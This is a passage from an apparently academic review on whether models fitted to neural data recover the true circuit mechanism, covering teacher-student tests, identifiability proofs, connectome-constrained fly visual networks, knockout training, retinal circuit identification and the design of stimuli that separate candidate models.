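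After fitting, the researchers used the true gates to train a separate decoder, which estimated n, m and h from the student's hidden states and the voltage. They scored the estimates by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. With three hidden states, the average R² for the three gates was 0.995 on recordings like those used in training but only 0.38 on new kinds of recording. With six hidden states, the average on new kinds of recording rose to 0.84. Extra states made the gates easier to estimate, so the smallest model that predicted consistently was not the best one for estimating them.

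Zang and colleagues then tested whether the decoded gates changed over time in the right way. They used the chain rule to convert the student's equations into rates of change for the decoded gates, and compared these with the true rates at the same moments. In voltage clamp, the results for m were:

| Hidden states | R² for the value of m | R² for the rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
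| 5 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

Much of the agreement in the first column of scores comes from the voltage, which the experimenter supplied and which alone predicts m with an R² of 0.976. The hidden states do add information, removing between 67 and 77 per cent of the squared error that remains.

Small errors in a fast gate's value can also lead to large errors in its rate of change. If e is the error in the decoded value of m, the error in its rate of change is −e/τ_m plus any mismatch between the student's dynamics and the true law. These two terms can cancel or add, so students with almost the same R² for the value of m can have very different dynamics. For an error of 0.01 in m, the first term has a magnitude of 0.1 per millisecond if the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, but only 0.002 per millisecond if it is 5 milliseconds.

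When the researchers applied the test to the true equations, rewritten in other coordinates, the rates had R² values of 0.995 and 0.970, so the test was not simply too strict. The problem also occurred with another type of student. S4D, a general-purpose sequence model, predicted better than the structured models and gave an R² of 0.993 for the value of m, but only 0.41 for its rate.

Another comparison shows why a student model needs the experimenter's intervention as an input. Two versions of an equation-finding method, one with this input and one without, decoded the gates about equally well on new kinds of recording (R² of 0.735 and 0.740, respectively). In voltage clamp, however, the R² for the rates of change was 0.63 with the input and −0.12 without it.

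The salamander interneuron test resembles the decoding of m because it compared the activity of units and cells, but not the dynamics that produce that activity.

### Students that recovered the dynamics

Some students do recover the right dynamics. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, worked with low-rank recurrent networks. Their matrix of connections has the form MNᵀ, where M and N have one row per unit but only a few columns. However many units the network has, its activity then follows a small set of variables z:

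τ dz/dt = −z + Nᵀφ(Mz) + noise

where φ is the units' response function. With two columns, z has two components, so one can draw the entire dynamics as arrows on a plane.

Pals and colleagues trained a rank-two teacher network to oscillate, added noise to its dynamics and recordings, and fitted a second low-rank network, the student, to the noisy recordings. The student recovered the oscillation, its frequency and the amount of noise in the dynamics. It also recovered the oscillation from simulated spike counts, though its variables could be scaled and shifted relative to the teacher's. Another teacher was trained to hold an angle in memory after a brief cue. It used an approximate ring attractor, a circle of nearly stable states, and a student given the same cues recovered the ring.

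The fitting method represents the possible values of z with many samples and uses the recordings to guide them. With too few samples, or samples that were not guided by the latest recording, the student estimated the wrong amount of noise. The student also had the teacher's general form, including the assumption that noise acts only along the few dimensions of z, which may not hold in a real circuit. The tests concerned the overall dynamics and activity, so they do not show that the student could identify each synapse.

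For linear systems, a proof states exactly what an experiment can determine. In *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) consider

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is the state of the system, u is the experimenter's input, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The input pushes the state in the directions given by B, and the system's own dynamics, A, then carry it in further directions. Together with the starting state x₀, these span the "visible subspace":

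V = span{x₀, B, Ax₀, AB, A²x₀, A²B, …}

The state can never leave the visible subspace V during the experiment. Ulusarslan and colleagues prove that if the input is varied enough, the data determine B and the effect of A on every state in V, but do not constrain the effect of A on other directions. If the system has n variables and V has k dimensions, n(n − k) numbers are undetermined, so the whole system is identifiable only if k = n.

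Suppose neurons 1 and 2 start at rest, receive the same input, decay at the same rate, and both connect to neuron 3. Their activities are always equal, so the experiment determines only the sum of their connection strengths to neuron 3. Strengths of 1 and 1 fit as well as 3 and −1, although neuron 2 excites neuron 3 in the first case and inhibits it in the second. The data still determine how neuron 3 responds when neurons 1 and 2 are equally active. Starting the experiment with only neuron 2 active would determine the individual strengths.

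The researchers confirmed the result in simulated systems with ten variables, where the visible subspace had between five and ten dimensions. Without noise, three standard methods recovered the visible part almost exactly, even when they got the whole system wrong. A fourth method, which used gradient descent, was less accurate for both the visible part and the whole system, so a unique answer doesn't guarantee that every method will find it. Noise made the three standard methods less accurate, but their errors remained smaller for the visible part than for the whole.

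The proof assumes exact measurements of every variable, or of enough combinations of them to reconstruct the full state, so it does not solve the problem of unrecorded neurons. It also assumes a linear system, which excludes the thresholds in retinal models.

For nonlinear circuits, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) also gives conditions under which experiments with interventions determine hidden dynamics up to an affine map (an invertible mixing of the hidden variables plus a constant shift). A student could then predict the dynamics correctly even if its individual variables don't correspond to individual cells. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) reports promising results for more detailed identification, using the retina as its example. It leaves to future work what can be guaranteed with limited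 data and how such guarantees depend on connections that skip a layer, such as the retina's direct connections from bipolar cells to ganglion cells.

### What successful recovery required

Predictive accuracy did not distinguish the models that recovered the mechanism from those that did not. The student model of the feedforward chain predicted very well, and the zebrafish program without wiring hints was almost perfect on familiar stimuli, but both relied on the wrong cause. The chain's student used a neuron's own activity because the true source was missing from the data. The zebrafish program had access to the true source but could predict responses to the familiar stimuli without using it.

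Recovery therefore seems to require data that include the signals driving the circuit, and experiments that vary those signals separately from their likely substitutes. The student must also be able to represent the teacher's mechanism, preferably with few other ways to produce the same output. Low-rank connections are not enough by themselves, since they helped Pals and colleagues' students but led Qian and colleagues' students to the wrong mechanism when most neurons were missing. Trying to recover less also helps, because the overall dynamics, or the part of a system that an experiment reaches, can be recoverable when the individual connections are not.

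Retinal encoding models meet some of these conditions. The experimenter knows the stimulus exactly, and the retina receives little input from elsewhere. But when researchers fit a network only to ganglion cells, the data include no interneurons. The salamander network also lacks synapses that weaken. Its filters may have compensated for this when it reproduced the omitted stimulus response, much as self-excitation compensated for missing neurons in the chain's student.

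Researchers could check this directly with a teacher-student test. They could simulate a retina in which a weakening amacrine synapse sets the timing of the burst, fit the salamander network's architecture to the simulated ganglion cells, and repeat the attribution analysis. If the analysis again identified pathways resembling bipolar cells, the original result would be poor evidence against an amacrine mechanism. They could also correlate the network's units with the simulated interneurons to see how often a network without the right synapse would pass the interneuron test.

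## Using wiring, silencing and chosen stimuli to narrow the possibilities

In a real animal, the mechanism is unknown, but researchers can collect more than recordings of the circuit's output. If a fitted network wrongly gives an OFF interneuron an inhibitory role, as the mixed channels did, a map of the synapses might reveal the mistake by showing no route from that interneuron to the ganglion cell. Silencing the interneuron would also reveal it. If two models are similar but not equivalent, a well-chosen stimulus can be enough to tell them apart, and it is usually the easiest test to try.

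### A fly visual system built from its wiring

Researchers can use electron microscopes to trace the neurons in a piece of tissue and count the synapses between them, producing a map called a connectome. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used such maps to model the fruit fly's motion pathways in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*.

The fly's optic lobe does much the same job as a mammal's retina and repeats a small circuit in hundreds of columns. The model has 64 cell types spread over 721 columns, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage h_i of neuron i follows

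τ_i dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j w_ij max(0, h_j) + resting voltage + light input

where only photoreceptors have the last term. Each weight w_ij is the product of a sign, a number of synapses and a strength per synapse. The number comes from the connectome, and the sign from studies of the cells' transmitters and receptors. The strength is unknown, but Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all connections between the same two cell types share it. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, while five synapses from a Tm3 cell could be stronger or weaker than either. Together with a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, these strengths make 734 unknown numbers. Without the connectome there would be well over a million.

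The researchers set these numbers by training the network to estimate motion in film clips. They used no neural recordings in training, so this is not an encoding model in the usual sense. A second network, the decoder, turned the modelled neurons' activity into an estimate of the motion. It received the activity at only one moment at a time and so could not detect motion by itself, which meant the modelled neurons had to compare earlier and later images.

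The fixed wiring rules out most of the exact equivalences found in ordinary networks. Each unit has a named cell type and a position in the eye, so units can't trade places. Mixing two cell types would generally require connections that the connectome doesn't contain. Swapping an ON unit for an OFF unit would reverse the signs of its inputs, which are fixed. Rescaling is still possible. A modeller can double the voltage of a cell type by doubling its resting voltage and the strength of its inputs from other types, then halve the strength of its outputs to them, and the rest of the network will behave as before.

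Several quite different sets of values for the 734 numbers may also solve the task, so Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model. They concentrated on the ten that estimated motion best and compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening was already known, and the best single version was right for 30. The models also predicted, in agreement with experiments, that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark ones, and that their input cells have no preference for direction.

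Predicting direction selectivity is better evidence for the approach than predicting ON and OFF responses. Networks with the real wiring and random values for the other parameters also predicted ON and OFF responses well. An inhibitory synapse turns a response to brightening into a response to darkening, so the signs of the synapses along the path from the photoreceptors may be enough to determine whether a cell is ON or OFF. The networks with random parameters predicted direction selectivity poorly, and so did trained networks that had only a list of which cell types connect.

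### Fifty versions with the same wiring

Even with the full connectome, the 50 versions disagreed about some cells. The T4c cell, which prefers upward motion in real flies, had the right preference in one group of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The average errors of the three groups on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The first two differ by less than half a per cent, so task error is weak evidence for choosing between models whose T4c cells prefer opposite directions.

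Lappalainen and colleagues traced the reversal to two cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4 cells from the sides. In the correct models, Mi4 responds to brightening and inhibits the T4c cell from above, with a delay. A bright edge moving down reaches Mi4 first, so the delayed inhibition arrives along with the excitation from the centre and cancels much of it. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, and the inhibition arrives too late to do this. In the reversed models, Mi4 and Mi9 have swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. Measuring T4c's direction preference in a fly would therefore be enough to rule out the reversed models and infer the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9 without recording from them.

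The groups formed separately for each cell type, so a version could model one cell type correctly and another incorrectly. In a later study of collision detection, *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of two trained versions to make a hybrid with accurate direction preferences in all eight subtypes of T4 and T5. This repair is sensible, but it requires knowing the correct direction preferences from experiments.

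A connectome seems to help more when it is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial teacher networks that recognised handwritten digits and had different proportions of their possible connections. Each student network received a list of its teacher's connections, without their strengths, and learned the same task. The median correlation between matching neurons in teacher and student was 0.85 when the teachers had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. When the students also received noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the median correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. The fly model probably lies between having no strengths and having noisy estimates of them, since synapse counts give relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not between pairs.

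### Why a connectome leaves activity undetermined

A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each neuron responds to its input. Suppose a neuron excites itself through a synapse of weight 0.5 and multiplies its total input I + 0.5r by a gain g:

τ dr/dt = −r + g(0.5r + I)

Its activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − 0.5g), which is 2τ when the gain g is 1 and 10τ when it is 1.8. Two neurons with identical wiring can therefore hold a memory for very different lengths of time.

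Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) investigated how many recordings would settle such questions in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. Their teacher networks included two built from real connectomes, one of a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and one of the circuit that tracks an adult fly's heading. The student network had the teacher's connections but not the gains and other properties of the teacher's neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar fitted the student to the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and checked its predictions for the rest.

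Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent patterns it contains, and not on the total number of neurons. So if the activity of 10,000 neurons has only a few patterns, recording a small, well-chosen group may be enough. This is probably because most changes to individual gains have little effect on the shared patterns, so the recordings have to constrain only the changes that do affect them. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record.

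Knowing the wiring helps a lot, since student models without the connectome failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. But the successful students had exactly the right wiring and the right kind of neuron, and predicting activity well above chance does not show that they recovered every gain.

Real connectomes are less complete. According to *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, researchers have to infer a connection's sign from the transmitter they think the cell uses, and any errors carry over into the simulation. They also have to convert synapse counts into strengths, though strength is probably not simply proportional to count. If a model has the wrong sign for a connection, fitting can compensate by changing other parameters, which puts the mechanism in the wrong place.

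Good performance on a task does not show that a model's wiring is correct either. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) trained networks to distinguish circles from stars, adjusting only connection strengths and the neurons' thresholds. Accuracy was 64 per cent with the connectome of an adult fly and 70 per cent with randomly redirected connections. One group of random networks used the same total length of wiring as the fly and still did better, because more of its connections were long. The real wiring outperformed only random versions that also kept the fly's distribution of connection lengths. Garcia-Duran and colleagues likewise found that a network with as many connections as the fly model, but without its detailed wiring, estimated motion with about 2 per cent less error. Searching for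 the best-performing wiring would therefore probably not lead to the fly's.

### FlyHack: four choices that changed the conclusion

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, took the 50 trained fly models and tested how far conclusions about them depended on choices made by the investigator.

One choice in testing models built with the fly's wiring is which other models to compare them with. Dhawan trained convolutional networks of three sizes on the same motion task, the smallest with as many parameters as the fly model and its decoder. Both kinds of model were then shown a reverse-phi stimulus, a pattern that swaps light and dark each time it moves a step. Flies and people tend to see it as moving backwards. At one combination of speed and stripe width, 37 of the 50 fly models output backward motion, but so did all ten of the small and medium convolutional networks, which have no fly wiring. This response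 alone therefore doesn't confirm that the fly models work like the fly. At a lower speed, only one of the fly models output backward motion.

Dhawan also searched for the smallest change to a moving pattern that would reverse a model's estimate of the pattern's direction. This change was 0.21 to 0.27 of the pattern's contrast for the fly models and 0.15 to 0.25 for the larger convolutional networks. For the smallest convolutional networks, it was only about 0.13 at two of the contrasts, roughly half that for the fly models. Much of the apparent advantage of the fly's wiring therefore came from comparing the fly models with small networks.

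The effect of removing a connection depends on what replaces it. Suppose a connection delivers a current that varies between 4 and 6, and the receiving cell responds only to the part above 4. Setting the current to zero silences the cell. Holding it at its average of 5 removes only the variation and leaves a steady response of 1. Zero is the right replacement for finding out what the cell needs in order to fire, but the average may be better for finding out where its information about the stimulus comes from.

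In ten of the models, Dhawan removed each of the 604 kinds of connection in turn, once by setting it to zero and once by substituting an average current. Dhawan then checked whether an attribution method, which uses derivatives to estimate the effect of each removal without carrying it out, could predict the results. When the method was designed for removal to zero but compared with the effects of substituting an average current, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.126. When the method matched the intervention, it was 0.872. The mismatch mattered much less for finding the most important connections. A randomly chosen member of the true top 20 ranked above a randomly chosen other connection 93 per cent of the time with the mismatched method and 97 per cent with the matched one. Attribution can therefore be a fair guide to which connections to test experimentally,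 even when it predicts the effects of removing them poorly.

Using an average can also mislead if it comes from the stimulus being tested, because it then carries information about that stimulus into the network. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's behaviour while averages of this kind replaced everything else. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those 16 sets contained any path from a photoreceptor to the decoder, so the other 13 could not have processed an image.

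A circuit can be described by its cell types or by its connections. Dhawan started with a core of 21 cell types and added others one at a time until most T4 and T5 cells regained their tuning. In one model this took nine extra cell types, which brought 164 kinds of connection with them. After pruning, 15 of those kinds were enough, and three of the nine cell types had none left. Describing the circuit by its added cell types would therefore have included three that it didn't need. The tuning criterion was also rather lenient, since it ignored the size of the response. When Dhawan also required the cells to respond between half and twice as strongly as in the full model, only two of the six circuits that the search had found in those ten models still passed.

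The last choice is which of the 50 models to study. The search for a small circuit succeeded in 25 of them. All 25 circuits included Mi1, but only 17 included Mi4. Silencing the output of the T4 and T5 cells left at most two of eight motion responses intact in 40 models, but six stayed intact in two others. Part of this effect is artificial, because T4 and T5 also supply eight of the decoder's 34 inputs. Even so, someone who studied a single model could have concluded either that these cells are essential to it or that they hardly matter.

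Across all 50 models, 190 of the 400 preferred directions of T4 and T5 cells were within 45 degrees of the fly's, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The real wiring clearly helps, but a model chosen at random from the 50 does not reliably describe these cells. For the ten models ranked best on the motion task, the figure was 51 of 80.

### Silencing cells while the model learns

The T4 and T5 experiments removed units after training. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, used silencing during training instead. They had behavioural data from flies, each with one of more than a dozen types of visual neuron silenced, and wanted a network with a separate unit for each type.

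Their method is called knockout training. Whenever the network trains on data from flies with a silenced cell type, the matching unit is switched off. In outline, the predicted behaviour is

y = F(m₁h₁, m₂h₂, …, m_C h_C)

where h_c is the activity of unit c, and m_c is 0 if the flies lacked that cell type and 1 otherwise. One set of weights has to predict the behaviour of the intact flies and of every silenced group.

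Ordinary fitting doesn't tie a unit to any particular cell type. Here, switching off a unit must change the network's output in the same way that silencing its cell type changes the fly's response, as a causal match requires. With the mixed channels p = 2a + b and q = a + 2b, the network's output (2/3)p − (1/3)q equals a, which is correct for the intact animal. Silencing the OFF cell in the animal leaves the response at a, but switching off q, the corresponding unit, changes the network's output to (4/3)a + (2/3)b. Training would correct this error by pushing the weights away from the mixture. This kind of training also fixes the order of the units, since each is labeled with a cell type from the start.

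The method still leaves each unit's scale arbitrary, because zero times any scale is zero. It also doesn't constrain how the earlier layers compute each h_c, so a unit could have the right effect on behaviour even if the wrong circuit produces its activity.

Redundant cells are harder to match to model units. Suppose two cell types carry the same signal and the behaviour follows whichever is larger. Silencing either type alone has no effect, so the data fit a network in which neither corresponding unit matters and some other unit drives the behaviour. Detecting this error would require flies with both types silenced. Twelve cell types form 66 pairs, so testing every pair would take many experiments. If the rest of a fly's brain adjusts to the silencing, training will also attribute the effects of that adjustment to the wrong units.

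Drugs are less selective than this, which is why the strychnine experiment could not single out one type of amacrine cell.

Knockout training fits the model to the silencing data, so a fair test needs perturbations that were not used in the fit. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes such a test for recurrent networks in which each unit represents one recorded neuron. Generic networks of this kind, fitted to normal activity, poorly predicted what happened when experimenters used light to switch neurons on or off. Adding some biological constraints improved the predictions.

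### Building known biology into a retinal model

Virgili and Marre expect that constraints of this sort, especially from connectomes, will soon help with the complexity of retinal models too. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* gives the clearest account of which ones matter. It considers a network

f(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + W₃x + b₂

in which x can stand for the output of bipolar cells, the units in the middle for amacrine cells, and W₃ for the direct connections from bipolar to ganglion cells. A direct path of this kind normally allows the ON/OFF swap.

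The theorem requires every entry of W₁ to be non-negative, which is reasonable because bipolar cells excite their targets. This constraint rules out the swap, which would reverse the sign of a whole filter. If every unit also has an input and an output, and no two units have parallel filters, the network's function determines all the weights apart from the order and scale of the units.

The proof has a catch, which the researchers acknowledge. It uses stimuli for which x is negative, and a bipolar cell cannot release a negative amount of transmitter. Suppose two bipolar cells excite a ganglion cell with a weight of 3 each. They also excite an amacrine cell that is active even without input, and this cell inhibits the ganglion cell:

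3(x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) = 2(x₁ + x₂) − 1

The two sides are equal whenever x₁ and x₂ are zero or more. A model with direct weights of 2 and no amacrine cell therefore makes the same predictions, and all its signs are right.

The researchers also ran teacher-student tests on simulated circuits with up to 96 synapses. They gave the student model the sign of each connection and ruled out many connections between cell types that don't meet in any layer of the retina. With about 500 possible connections left, an L1 penalty and enough data, the student recovered most of each circuit. It failed when they removed the sign constraints. The type of stimulus mattered when data were scarce. Reaching a recovery score of 0.9 took about 400 random checkerboards or 630 photographs. The researchers also made recovery easier by fixing the thresholds in advance, which removed the ambiguity of scale.

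They then applied the method to ganglion cells in the mouse retina. The student contained all the parts of four candidate circuits and had 417 free parameters. When fitted to simulated data, it recovered the right candidate every time. When fitted to recordings from 14 cells of one type, the transient OFF alpha cell, it always produced a combination of the candidates. The combination included inhibition driven by ON bipolar cells, for which there was already strong evidence, and a new excitatory pathway from bipolar cells that respond linearly. Recovering the known inhibition is encouraging. The new pathway is less certain, because the student could represent every simulated circuit in the test but may not be able to represent the real retina.

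Schröder and colleagues (2020) built an earlier, smaller model covering one layer of retinal synapses. According to *Fine-Grained System Identification*, they chose the circuit's structure themselves and estimated its parameters, but did not try to find out which connections exist.

A wrong choice of structure can be hard to notice, because every unit still has the name of a cell. Suppose the light in the centre of a receptive field provides excitation c, the light around it provides inhibition s, and horizontal cells subtract s before the signal reaches the bipolar cell's threshold. The ganglion cell's response is then max(0, c − s). A modeller who leaves out horizontal cells might let an amacrine cell inhibit the ganglion cell instead:

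max(0, max(0, c) − max(0, s))

When neither c nor s is negative, the two models always agree. With c = 5 and s = 2, both give 3. The second model looks entirely biological, with bipolar cells that excite and amacrine cells that inhibit. Because its units are labelled as cells, it predicts that blocking the amacrine cell will raise the response to 5, which no one would predict from a network with anonymous units. In the real circuit, the response will stay at 3.

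### Synaptic strengths in a simulated mouse cortex

Constraints can also select between solutions that fit equally well. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons of 19 types and 24 million connections. Anatomical data determined the chance that two neurons connect, and training adjusted only the strengths of the connections. They trained the model to match the firing rates, selectivity and synchrony of neurons in mice that watched moving stripes. A penalty kept the connection strengths close to the range that physiologists had measured for each pair of cell types.

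Ito and colleagues trained ten models with this penalty and ten without it. Both sets matched the recordings about equally well, with scores for firing rate and orientation selectivity that differed by no more than 0.04, but their synapses followed different rules. With the penalty, excitatory neurons in the upper layers had stronger connections to neurons that preferred the same direction of motion. Without it, the connections between these neurons were weaker when their preferred orientations were similar. In general, the models without the penalty also had strong connections between neurons with very similar responses and between neurons with opposite responses.

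The recordings could not have shown which set of models was right. Electron microscopy gives some support to the models with the penalty, because larger synapses did join neurons with similar direction preferences in some of the pathways they predicted. But the data were sufficient to test only a few pathways. In the upper layers, where removing the penalty reversed the rule, the expected effect is too weak for the anatomical data to confirm. For that pathway, the choice between models still depends mainly on trusting the measured range of strengths.

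### Stimuli that separate models

Two models that differ in any measurable way will predict different responses to some stimulus, though possibly a rare one. As Dhawan notes, Golan and colleagues argued in 2020 that stimuli are more informative when candidate models make different predictions about them. Telling two models apart may take more than five minutes of recording when their predictions differ by 5 per cent, but it takes only a few seconds with a stimulus for which they differ by 50 per cent.

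The most direct method is to search for the stimulus that makes the difference between two models' predictions as large as possible, then show it to the animal. Other designs need only one model and test a particular claim that it makes. For instance, take an LN model that adds the contrasts of two image patches, max(0, x₁ + x₂), and a subunit model that applies a threshold to each, max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂):

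| Stimulus (x₁, x₂) | LN model | Subunit model |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 3 |
| (−3, 3) | 0 | 3 |

Metamers are different stimuli to which a model gives the same response. The last three stimuli in the table are metamers for the LN model, so the model is wrong about any cell that responds to them differently. A cell that responded more to both (3, −3) and (−3, 3) than to a grey screen would rule out every LN model whose output rises with its input, whatever its filter, because a filter that gives a positive result for one of these stimuli gives a negative result for the other. Metamers are useful because they test whether a cell responds to differences that the model ignores, which ordinary images may hardly reveal.

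A model's most exciting input is the stimulus that, within some limit on contrast, produces its largest response. An experimenter can show this stimulus to the real cell and check whether it produces a larger response than other images do. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the clip with the strongest effect on their model's T4c cell began with a dark disc, although T4 cells respond to bright edges. Ito and colleagues computed most exciting images for their simulated neurons and found that many of the images for upper-layer neurons resembled those reported for real mouse neurons. But a most exciting input tests only the peak of the response. It would not distinguish the LN model from the subunit model, because at a fixed contrast both respond most when the two patches are equally bright.

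To measure a local receptive field, an experimenter shows a reference image with many small changes and works out which changes raise or lower the firing rate. An LN model predicts a filter that changes only in strength from one reference image to another. The subunit model predicts a filter that covers only the first patch when the reference image is (3, −3) and only the second when it is (−3, 3). Finding two filters with different shapes would therefore rule out the LN model, and in this simple case it would also reveal the two subunits.

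Sometimes all the candidate models fail on a stimulus. Flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of repeated gradual rises and sharp drops in brightness, as though it were moving. Before testing the 50 fly models on this pattern, Dhawan predicted that at least 35 would match the fly's direction, and that the direction would reverse when the pattern was reversed. No model did both, and the convolutional networks failed as well. The failure may not be entirely due to the models, because the exact brightness of the projector used in the fly experiment was unavailable and the simulation had no eye movements. If the failure is real, modellers will have to change the class of model or its training rather than choose a different model from the collection.

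None of these designs can distinguish models that compute exactly the same function. Such models have the same metamers, the same most exciting inputs and the same local receptive fields, because all three depend only on the output. For example, the upright and rotated filters both have the local filter (6, 8) around the stimulus (3, 4). To tell such models apart, an experimenter has to change the circuit or look inside it.

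Even then, the stimulus matters. In the example with the missing horizontal cells, suppose an experimenter blocks the amacrine cells and shows a small spot that covers only the centre. The surround signal s is zero, so the model with the amacrine cell and the circuit with the horizontal cell both give a response of 5, and the experiment can't distinguish them. If the spot is large enough to make s = 2, the model still predicts 5, but the circuit gives 3.
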